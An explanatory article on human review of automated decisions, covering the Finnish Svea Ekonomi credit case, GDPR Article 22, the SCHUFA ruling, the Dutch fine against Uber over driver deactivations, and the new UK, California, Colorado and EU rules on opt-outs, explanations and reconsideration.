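# Human Review of Automated Decisions: The Right to a Human Alternative and How Well People and AI Decide Together

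## What automated decisions and human review are

Human review of automated decisions is a safeguard in which a person checks, routinely or on request, what software has decided about somebody. An automated decision is any decision about a person that software produces, such as refusing a loan or suspending a benefit payment. It is solely automated when no human meaningfully takes part, meaning that nobody with the power to change the outcome has formed their own view. Software that only supplies a score or recommendation to a human who then decides is usually called decision support. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) lists recruitment, healthcare triage, content moderation and predictive policing among the fields where organisations use software to make or support decisions.

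### From data to refusal

In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch describes the case in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The company's own records and a register of payment defaults showed nothing against him, so the decision depended on a score from an outside provider. With no defaults to use, the scoring system relied on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, and gave points based on the share of people in each group with poor credit records. Men got fewer points than women because they default more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The application did not ask about his income, and nobody looked into it. His score did not meet the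 company's criteria, but he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

Most automated decisions roughly follow the steps that *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes: an organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The threshold is a cut-off that someone at the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) picks in advance. After that, the process can run with no one present.

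When the man asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any. It then said that the rating came from a statistical service that did not consider the individual applicant's creditworthiness, and agreed that this might seem unfair to him. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to a tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination and set a fine of 100,000 euros if the company continued it. A year later Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman classed the company's online credit service as automated decision-making under EU law. The European Data Protection Board republished that ombudsman's notice as *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019).

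The case is unusual mainly because so much of it became public. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said in a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, that other creditors used similar scoring. In *Computer sagt Nein* (2023), Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) announced a 300,000-euro fine against a bank that had not been open about its automated refusal of a credit card. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's commissioner (HmbBfDI) reported a 492,000-euro fine against a financial company whose software had turned down several customers with good credit. In April 2026, Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), found that some lenders had still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

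### Where a human can stand

According to the Data Protection Ombudsman's classification, no human assessed applications like this one before the refusal went out. A human could have done so at four points.

A loan officer could have made the decision with the score as advice. The officer would have seen the low points but also the clean payment record, and could have asked for a payslip. This is decision support. Its weakness is that people tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. An officer who just copies the score into the decision box adds only a signature. The legal scholar Bygrave (2000) argued in *Minding the machine* that a decision formally ascribed to a person can still be solely automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final.

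Alternatively, the software could have produced a refusal that a human had to approve before it took effect. This resembles decision support, except that the human starts from a finished decision and has to find a reason to reject it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding American policy paper, recommends human consideration before any high-risk decision in sensitive fields, giving criminal sentencing and medical care as examples.

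The company could also have offered reconsideration on request. With this approach, the decision has already taken effect, and the affected person (the one the decision is about) has to learn of it, object, and wait, which can be the worst part. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with small discrepancies in their files. The authorities withheld their wages and seized their tax returns without giving them a chance to explain themselves to anyone. For systems that can do such immediate damage, the Office wants a human available right away, if possible before the harm occurs.

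Finally, the man could have had a way to apply without the software, such as taking his payslips to a branch in person. This is a human alternative. American benefit offices have mostly kept their paper and telephone processes alongside the online ones, and many call centres still let a caller dial zero for an operator. A human alternative matters most to people who can't get far enough through the automated system to receive a decision. Colorado, for example, required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone. Applicants without one had no decision for a reviewer to reconsider, so they needed another way to apply. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, none was readily available.

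Real procedures often combine these positions. In many American states, software compares the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file. An election official reviews any mismatches, and if the official cannot resolve one, the voter can supply a new signature or other information. At least 24 states require by law that voters get this chance.

### Reviewing a case and overseeing a system

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output. If a reviewer at Svea Ekonomi had reopened the man's file, found steady wages, and granted the loan, that override would have got him his building materials. The system would still have used the same table of points to score the next Finnish-speaking man from the countryside.

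Human review normally concerns a single decision, while human oversight means monitoring a whole system, with the power to correct or stop it. The Finnish tribunal acted on the whole system, since it prohibited the scoring method rather than just reopening one application.

Reviewing a decision and overseeing the system require different information. A reviewer needs the file and whatever the applicant can add to it. Someone overseeing the system needs figures across many cases on who gets refused, how many people ask for a review, how long they wait, and how often the reviewer changes the result. No single file would have shown that the scoring favoured Swedish speakers. But all the aggregate figures can look fine even when the system is badly wrong about one person.

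Review can inform oversight, but only if the organisation arranges for it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy recommends that when a reviewer overrules a decision, the organisation should enter the new decision in every part of the system, undo the consequences of the old one, and take steps to prevent the error from happening again. Otherwise a company can keep correcting the same mistake indefinitely for each person who complains.

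### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A threshold produces two kinds of error. When a lender's software flags applicants as likely to default, a false positive is a flagged applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an unflagged applicant who defaults. "Positive" here means flagged, which is bad news for the applicant. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would default, whatever their score.

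The figures below are invented. Of 1,000 applicants, 10 percent would default (the base rate). The software flags 80 percent of those who would default and 10 percent of those who would repay, and the lender refuses everyone flagged.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 (correct) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Granted | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (correct) | 830 |
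| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software sorts 890 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, but 90 of the 170 people it refuses would have repaid, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. This happens because good payers far outnumber bad ones. The software refuses 10 percent of the 900 good payers, which is 90 people, and 80 percent of the 100 bad payers, which is 80.

The effect grows as the base rate falls. Keep the same software and let only 1 percent of applicants be future defaulters. It now refuses 8 of the 10 defaulters and 99 of the 990 good payers, and about 93 percent of its refusals are wrong. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the software flags and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

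*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This is why a system that looks for something rare, as fraud detection often does, can be accurate by most measures even though most of the people it flags are innocent.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for another reason. A lender that granted every loan in the table would be right 900 times, ten more than the software, but would lend to all 100 defaulters. Which policy is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and to whom. A false positive harms the applicant, while a false negative initially harms the lender. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, someone has to add a fact that the score left out or interpret the existing facts better than the model does, which is the main practical argument for having a reviewer.

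Review on request also covers only part of the table. The 170 refused applicants may complain, but the 20 who got loans they will not repay have no reason to. The lender discovers its false negatives when those loans become bad debts. It ordinarily doesn't find out which refused applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them, so its false positives mostly stay hidden unless someone contests a refusal.

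The points that led to the refusal of the Finnish application were group base rates. Men in Finland may well default more often than women, but that is weak evidence about one man with no defaults. According to AlgorithmWatch, the tribunal held that a lender may not refuse credit solely on the basis of a score that contains nothing about the applicant's own credit history.

### How the safeguard entered the law

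The French data protection law of January 1978 (final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*, 1977) barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile at all, and barred public bodies and private firms from basing one on such a profile alone. It also gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning used against them. By Bygrave's count, fewer than a handful of countries had anything similar before the EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995. Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC told member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had argued for such a rule on the grounds that people lose any influence over institutions that judge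 them by their "data shadow", and that a human decision-maker may attach "too much weight" to a result that looks objective. The second reason was prescient, though odd for a rule about decisions made without a human. Where a contract made the automated decision permissible, Article 15 required safeguards such as a chance for the person to put their point of view, but it did not specify that a human had to hear it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable from May 2018, filled that gap. Its Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, includes a right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision when the deployer relies on a contract or on consent.

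The wider idea got its name in the United States in October 2022, when the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* listed "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback" as the last of its five principles. The principle covers opting out of an automated system beforehand, appealing its decisions afterwards, and getting help when it breaks down. It also applies to decisions that are only partly automated. However, it creates no legal right, and people can opt out only "where appropriate", which leaves considerable discretion to whoever runs the system.

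Any such promise raises two separate questions. The first is whether a human is really available. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes a hospital that denied a patient pain medication because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation herself, doctors were afraid to override the system, and she did not get the medication.

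The second question is whether the human improves the decision. The same Office acknowledges that a human fallback "will not always have the right answer". A reviewer who randomly reversed half of the 170 refusals in the table above would, on average, approve 45 good payers and 40 defaulters. To do better, the reviewer has to be able to tell the two groups apart with the software's answer already on the screen.

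## When a decision counts as automated in law

An affected person can usually insist on human review only if the decision counts as automated under the applicable law. In the EU, the main provision is Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers a decision only if all three of its conditions are met, however much software went into the result.

### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated, so a spreadsheet formula that rejects everyone under 21 counts as automated processing just as a neural network does.

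There has to be a decision, a word the GDPR does not define. Its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention. Svea Ekonomi's refusal of the Finnish applicant fits the credit example almost exactly. Cases are harder when a computer produces something earlier in the process, such as a score, and somebody else acts on it.

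The decision also has to rest *solely* on automated processing. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rule only if the person has real influence on the result, and the authority and competence to change it. Europe's data protection authorities set out this standard in joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a company could escape the rule by having an employee click once. Bygrave had also rejected that reading under the 1995 directive.

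Finally, the decision must have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for example when an authority denies a housing benefit or a border agency refuses entry. For "similarly significant" effects, the factors in the guidelines include how much the decision alters a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it shuts the person out of something. Decisions about credit, jobs and university places qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, although the authorities thought that repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to people in financial trouble might.

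Lawyers long disagreed about what Article 22 requires when a decision meets all three conditions. It is worded as a "right", so a company could argue that it may automate such decisions until someone objects. The authorities read it as a ban that applies even if no one objects, and in 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU agreed. The difference matters because many people never learn that their rejection was automated, so they can't object to it.

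### The three exceptions

A deployer can lawfully make such a decision without a human if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the affected person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, where the deployer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case.

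Most of the argument is about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. The guidelines define it narrowly, so full automation is not necessary if the deployer could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. But one of their examples helps employers. A business that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job may find it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates without first using software to filter out irrelevant applications, so the filter may be necessary. The guidelines do not specify where the line falls between tens of thousands of applications and, say, 200.

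Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. The exception for decisions authorised by law is more useful to public bodies. The preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something a law might authorise.

Article 22 itself guarantees human intervention after an automated decision only under the contract and consent exceptions. When a law authorises the decision, the safeguards depend on that law.

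### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to banks and other firms, which then decide whether to do business with that person. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its customers made decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ sued.

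If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 had a gap. The agency would have no duties to OQ under the rules on automated decisions because the bank, not the agency, had made the decision. But the bank could not explain a score it had bought. If a bank employee had signed the refusal, the bank could also argue that its decision was not solely automated.

The Court of Justice closed the gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly, citing the risk of circumvention. It also relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost every case when the score is too low.

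Oddly, having a person involved at the bank no longer settles whether a decision counts as automated. A loan officer may have handled OQ's application, but the score can still count as solely automated because nobody took part in producing it.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, so whether a score counts as a decision or only as information may depend on which bank uses it, and the agency may not know which it is. The Court also left it to the German court to examine whether national law authorised the scoring under the second exception. The judgment concerned credit agencies, though its reasoning seems to apply equally well to vendors that score job applicants or tenants.

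### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 began with a complaint in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it with the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers in 2020 and extended it in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the complaint's main subjects as the information drivers received, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. There were 171 drivers, according to a European Data Protection Board (EDPB) summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

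Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). It dealt with the complaint in parts. It fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. The last part concerned the deactivations, which took place between 2018 and 2022. The AP fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for them in a decision dated 17 August 2026. According to the Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, this was the second-largest GDPR fine, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

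According to the AP, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings, and temporarily blocked a driver's account when it suspected fraud. Reuters reports that the suspected fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. A blocked driver earned nothing through Uber. The AP found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). She was asking for review before a block took effect, not just a chance to complain afterwards.

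Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way to contest a suspension. It also argued that few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates drivers by software alone, which would come close to an admission. But Reuters, which the article cites for Uber's response, reported that Uber denied ever having done so.

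These replies address different conditions of Article 22. If a person approved every permanent deactivation, and did so meaningfully, those decisions were not solely automated and the AP was wrong about them. The claim that suspensions were brief is irrelevant to whether they were solely automated. At most it suggests that a short block is not significant enough, which is hard to argue to someone who lives on the fares. The figure of 126 drivers covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. It is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the rule.

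The AP calculated the fine from Uber's 2025 turnover, which Rijo gives as about 44.5 billion euros. The legal maximum is 4 percent of worldwide turnover, or roughly 1.78 billion euros, and the fine was a little under half of that. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB. Uber has also appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

If the AP's account is right, the case was not a hard test of what "solely" means, because there was no human contribution to assess. Companies that have read the decision will probably make sure a human is involved in similar decisions.

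### The British reversal

The United Kingdom kept the EU rule in its own version of the GDPR until 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced it. The new conditions are similar. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

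EU law bans these decisions with some exceptions, while the British rules now permit most of them with safeguards. The deployer has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old limits still apply, in modified form, mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A British employer that wants software to reject applicants therefore no longer has to show that this is necessary for a contract. It still needs a lawful reason to process the data, as it would for any processing, but its own legitimate interests can now be enough.

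If Uber's software had suspended drivers in London after that date without a human involved, that alone would not have been illegal. Uber would have had to provide the safeguards, and a regulator would have checked whether they worked. This approach puts more of the burden on drivers, who have to complain while their accounts are blocked.

Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations declaring that particular kinds of cases do, or do not, count as having meaningful human involvement. The Court of Justice decided SCHUFA after the UK left the EU, so the judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

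### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator completed its own rules in September 2025. They apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, and the duties relating to automated decisions begin in January 2027. Those duties concern technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The second phrase is narrower than it sounds, because it means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

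The rules list the kinds of decisions they apply to instead of using a general phrase like "similarly significant". The list covers decisions about financial services, housing, education, healthcare and work, including independent contracting. For workers, it covers not only hiring but also matters such as suspension and termination, so it would apply to a block like the ones in the Uber case.

An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the human treats as a key factor. Businesses objected that this would include a great deal of ordinary software, and the regulator removed it.

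Colorado's law covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, so it can apply to a deployer even if a human makes the final choice. This wording is closer to what California dropped.

### One job application under four tests

Suppose a retailer receives 4,000 applications for 40 warehouse jobs. It buys software from a vendor to score each applicant from 0 to 100, and 3,000 score below 60. The example assumes that the law in question applies to the retailer and that the software uses no sensitive data. The retailer could proceed in three ways. It could let the software automatically reject everyone below 60. It could have a recruiter look at the list of 3,000 names and click "reject all". Or it could have the recruiter read every application, with the score at the top of the page, and decide.

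| Test | Software rejects | Recruiter clicks "reject all" | Recruiter reads each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely" automated (Article 22) | Covered, and banned unless an exception applies | Covered, because the recruiter has no real influence | Not covered, but the vendor's score may be if the recruiter draws strongly on it |
| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" (Article 22A) | Covered, and allowed with safeguards | Covered, and allowed with safeguards | Not covered if the involvement is meaningful |
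| California: "replace or substantially replace" | Covered | Covered, because the recruiter analysed nothing | Not covered if the recruiter can interpret the score and depart from it |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Covered | Probably covered, if the score affects who gets the job |

The four tests give the same result for the overnight rejection and, as written, for the bulk click. They give different results when the recruiter reviews the application properly. In that case, the difference between the EU and Colorado depends on how much the score influenced the decision. This is hard to establish even for the recruiter, who may sincerely believe that a score of 41 didn't affect how they read the application.

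Many employers would instead have the recruiter start with the highest score and stop when the jobs are filled. If that happens after 300 files, the software was decision support for those 300 people. No human looked at the other 3,700 applications, which failed because of their scores. There is a good argument that those applicants received a solely automated decision under Article 22, even though the retailer could truthfully say that a recruiter chose every person it hired.

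### What a nominal human is worth

A "solely" test gives the deployer a reason to add a human reviewer, but not to ensure that the review is any good. If the recruiter spends five minutes on each of the 3,000 low-scoring applications, the review takes 250 hours. Clicking "reject all" takes a few seconds. If both took the retailer outside Article 22, the retailer would have a strong incentive to choose the click. Applicants would then be worse off than under open automation, because they would lose the right to human intervention even though no human had looked at their applications.

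The law requires human involvement to be meaningful, which is why the table shows the click as covered. This works if someone can tell meaningful review from nominal review. But the retailer's records may contain the same entry, "reviewed by recruiter", for an application that somebody read and one that nobody opened. The applicant sees only the rejection. A regulator can ask for log files and time stamps, but usually only after a complaint, and an applicant who believes that a person decided has less reason to complain. The rule against nominal review is sound, but a deployer can often expect to break it without being caught.

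The SCHUFA ruling reduces the incentive in a different way, by placing the decision at a point in the process where no human is involved. It helps most when the score comes from another organisation. If the retailer built its own software, the recruiter and the score would belong to the same organisation, and a court would probably go back to examining what the recruiter actually did.

A test like Colorado's removes more of the incentive to add a nominal human review, because a signature at the end does not undo the score's influence. But it also covers many cases in which a competent person used a tool sensibly, and a deployer cannot avoid the duties by making a nominal review real. Whether the test is worth these drawbacks depends on how often human review is real in practice. If most reviewers just follow the score, a "solely" test leaves out many decisions that software effectively made.

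### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws. The new text would replace the "right not to be subject" to these decisions with a statement that they are allowed only in the three existing situations. More importantly, it would allow a decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

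The main argument for this is legal certainty. A human could make almost any decision given enough time, so on a strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would hardly ever apply, and a lender that offers instant online loans can't be sure whether its business is legal. The Commission's proposal would keep the right to ask for a human. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate, records the Commission's assurance that the package as a whole should simplify the rules and improve competitiveness without weakening protection.

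The main objection is that the word "necessary" would then restrict very little. At present, an applicant who was one of 200 can argue that automation was unnecessary because a recruiter could easily have read every application. Under the new wording that argument would no longer count, and the employer could automate the rejection whether it had 200 applications or 20,000. Applicants would have to ask for a human to review the decision, whereas now a human has to be involved beforehand. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), counted the change to Article 22 among several that would have affected "core structural elements of the GDPR".

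EDRi wrote about what the change would have done because the member states had already moved against it. On 20 February 2026, the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which represents their governments, circulated a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*. According to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, this draft deleted the Commission's proposal on automated decisions and left the existing ban in place. EDRi also reported that the change appeared to be gone, and welcomed its removal.

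The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The deletion probably survived. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, covers the position's GDPR amendments, from the treatment of pseudonymised data to the deadline for reporting breaches, and lists no change to Article 22. The summary may omit some changes, so it is weaker evidence than the position's wording.

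Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026, which does not bind Parliament. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. On 24 November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) that negotiations with the Council could begin only once Parliament had adopted its position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February, too late for the end-of-2026 deadline that the EU's heads of government had set for all such packages. Even if these negotiations leave Article 22 unchanged, it may come up for revision again. According to *Datenschutz-Reform*,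 the Commission has hinted that its wider review of EU digital law could lead to a larger reform of the GDPR.

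## What a person can ask for, and what follows when they ask

Once the law treats a decision as automated, what the affected person can do about it depends largely on when they act. Before the decision, they may be able to opt out of the software altogether. While they are still applying, they may be able to insist on speaking to someone. After a refusal, they may be able to get reasons, correct wrong data, or have a person decide again. A law can grant one of these remedies and withhold the rest, so they are not a single "right to a human".

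### Refusing the software in advance

From 1 January 2027, a California business that leaves a significant decision entirely to software must tell people beforehand and generally let them opt out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the notice must describe how the business will decide about people who opt out. The business therefore needs a second process that works, as Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, also points out.

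Under the main exception, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. The business, not the applicant, chooses which to offer. Many businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because anyone could opt out, while only people who have lost something and are willing to complain will appeal. A further exception removes both options when the software only assesses someone's ability to perform, for hiring or admission, and does so without unlawful discrimination. The retailer with 4,000 applications for warehouse jobs might not have to offer either option if its score really measures whether applicants can do the work.

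Colorado's new law on automated decisions has no opt-out, but the state's older privacy act has one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, people can opt out of profiling used for decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. A company may refuse if a human was sufficiently involved in the decision, as long as it gives the person certain information about it. How the two laws fit together is still unclear.

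In the EU, a person can in effect opt out by withholding consent, if the deployer has no other justification.

### Reaching a human during a transaction

Some people want to ask a human what a clause means before they sign, rather than dispute a decision made by software. Directive 2023/2673, an EU law on financial services sold at a distance, covers them. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can ask for a human before concluding the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. Member states had to apply their national versions from 19 June 2026. Where EU law on a particular product has its own rules on explanations, those generally take precedence.

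The directive aims to help customers understand the product. It does not require the human in the chat window to have any power over whether they get it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar but looser rule requiring online intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools.

### Getting an explanation

An applicant who doesn't know why the software refused them has little to say to a reviewer. They can send payslips, but those won't help if income had nothing to do with the refusal. If Svea Ekonomi had told the Finnish applicant that a Swedish speaker with the same record would have got the loan, he would have known what to complain about.

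The Court of Justice of the EU made this connection in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and lawyers had argued for years about what that phrase meant.

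The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result. A complicated formula or a description of every computing step is not enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. It linked the duty to explain to Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which lets people express their view and contest the decision, because they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

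Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a national court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft instructions for applying these principles. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* summarises two kinds of explanation that organisations would have to give. People should get a general explanation without asking, usually before the decision, that covers the process, the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. On request, they should also get a personal explanation that covers the data used about them,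 how much each factor counted in their case, and any intermediate scores. The authority also objects to words like "may" and "possibly", citing an Amsterdam court that found them unclear. A company that withholds information to protect a secret, or to stop people gaming the system, would have to give concrete grounds and tell the person that the explanation is incomplete.

A company's ability to explain a decision accurately depends partly on the model it uses. With a simple decision tree, an analyst can follow an application from the inputs to the refusal. For complex models, companies often use methods that estimate each factor's influence without tracing the model's own steps. Douglas points out that these estimates are approximate and get less reliable as models get more complex. A wrong explanation may be worse than none, since the applicant then uses their one appeal to argue about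 the wrong factor. Douglas concludes that fully automated decisions should be limited to models simple enough to interpret. That would solve the problem but lose some accuracy in cases where a complex model is better.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. A person can use it if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply even if a human made the final decision, so it covers many cases that the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions does not. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not entitle the person to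 a new decision.

It is also not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The original date was 2 August 2026. According to *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), an amendment has since moved the principal duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, which suggests that its original date still holds. But it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that it makes little sense to apply one without the other.

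### Correcting the data

A person may not need a reviewer if the problem is a wrong fact. The hospital patient whose records included her dog's prescriptions first needed those records corrected. Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected, and can make an organisation restrict its use of disputed data while it checks whether the data is accurate.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, lets people correct inaccurate data behind an unfavourable decision, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) gives the example of a tenant who has to pay two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because software put the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the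 risk score and the data behind it, in this case the tenant's rental history and credit score. The tenant could have somebody else's eviction removed from the rental history, but could not demand that the landlord change the risk score just because it seems unfair.

The law firm Seyfarth notes that the same draft would let people obtain the scores, rankings and predictions used about them, in a form that helps them decide whether to seek a correction or a review. This is sensible because the two remedies deal with different mistakes. A correction would not have helped the Finnish applicant, since the facts that lowered his score were true.

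### Having somebody decide again

The laws differ on who has to reconsider a decision, and some of them have only just begun to apply.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Who has to reconsider | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated, under the contract and consent exceptions | A human | Since May 2018 |
| EU Directive 2023/2225 | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | The lender, as part of "human intervention" | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
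| EU Directive 2024/2831 | Decisions about platform workers that software makes or supports | The platform, under a "human review" provision | National rules due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's regulations | Significant decisions without human involvement | A human, if the business offers no opt-out | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Unfavourable decisions that software materially influences | A trained human, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | From 1 January 2027, but enforcement is on hold |
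| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated | Unspecified | Since September 2020 |

Under the GDPR, the deployer normally has a month to respond and can take two more months if the request is complex. Article 22(3) does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so a driver's blocked account stays blocked.

The consumer credit directive covers most loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. A borrower can demand an explanation, give their side and request a review if the lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the decision. A lender that rejects an application after such an assessment must tell the applicant about these rights. If Finland's rules are in place, a Finnish applicant refused today could challenge the decision much more easily than the man in 2015 could.

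The platform work directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, not just to review it afterwards. The Dutch authority thought Uber should have arranged this under the GDPR. The worker must get written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can discuss the decision with a contact person. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to give a substantiated reply. Self-employed drivers and couriers have these rights too.

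Both deadlines have passed, but some people in the EU may still not have these rights. A directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own law. If a state is late in passing that law, people generally can't rely on the directive in a dispute with a private company. A courier therefore has to check whether their country has passed the law yet.

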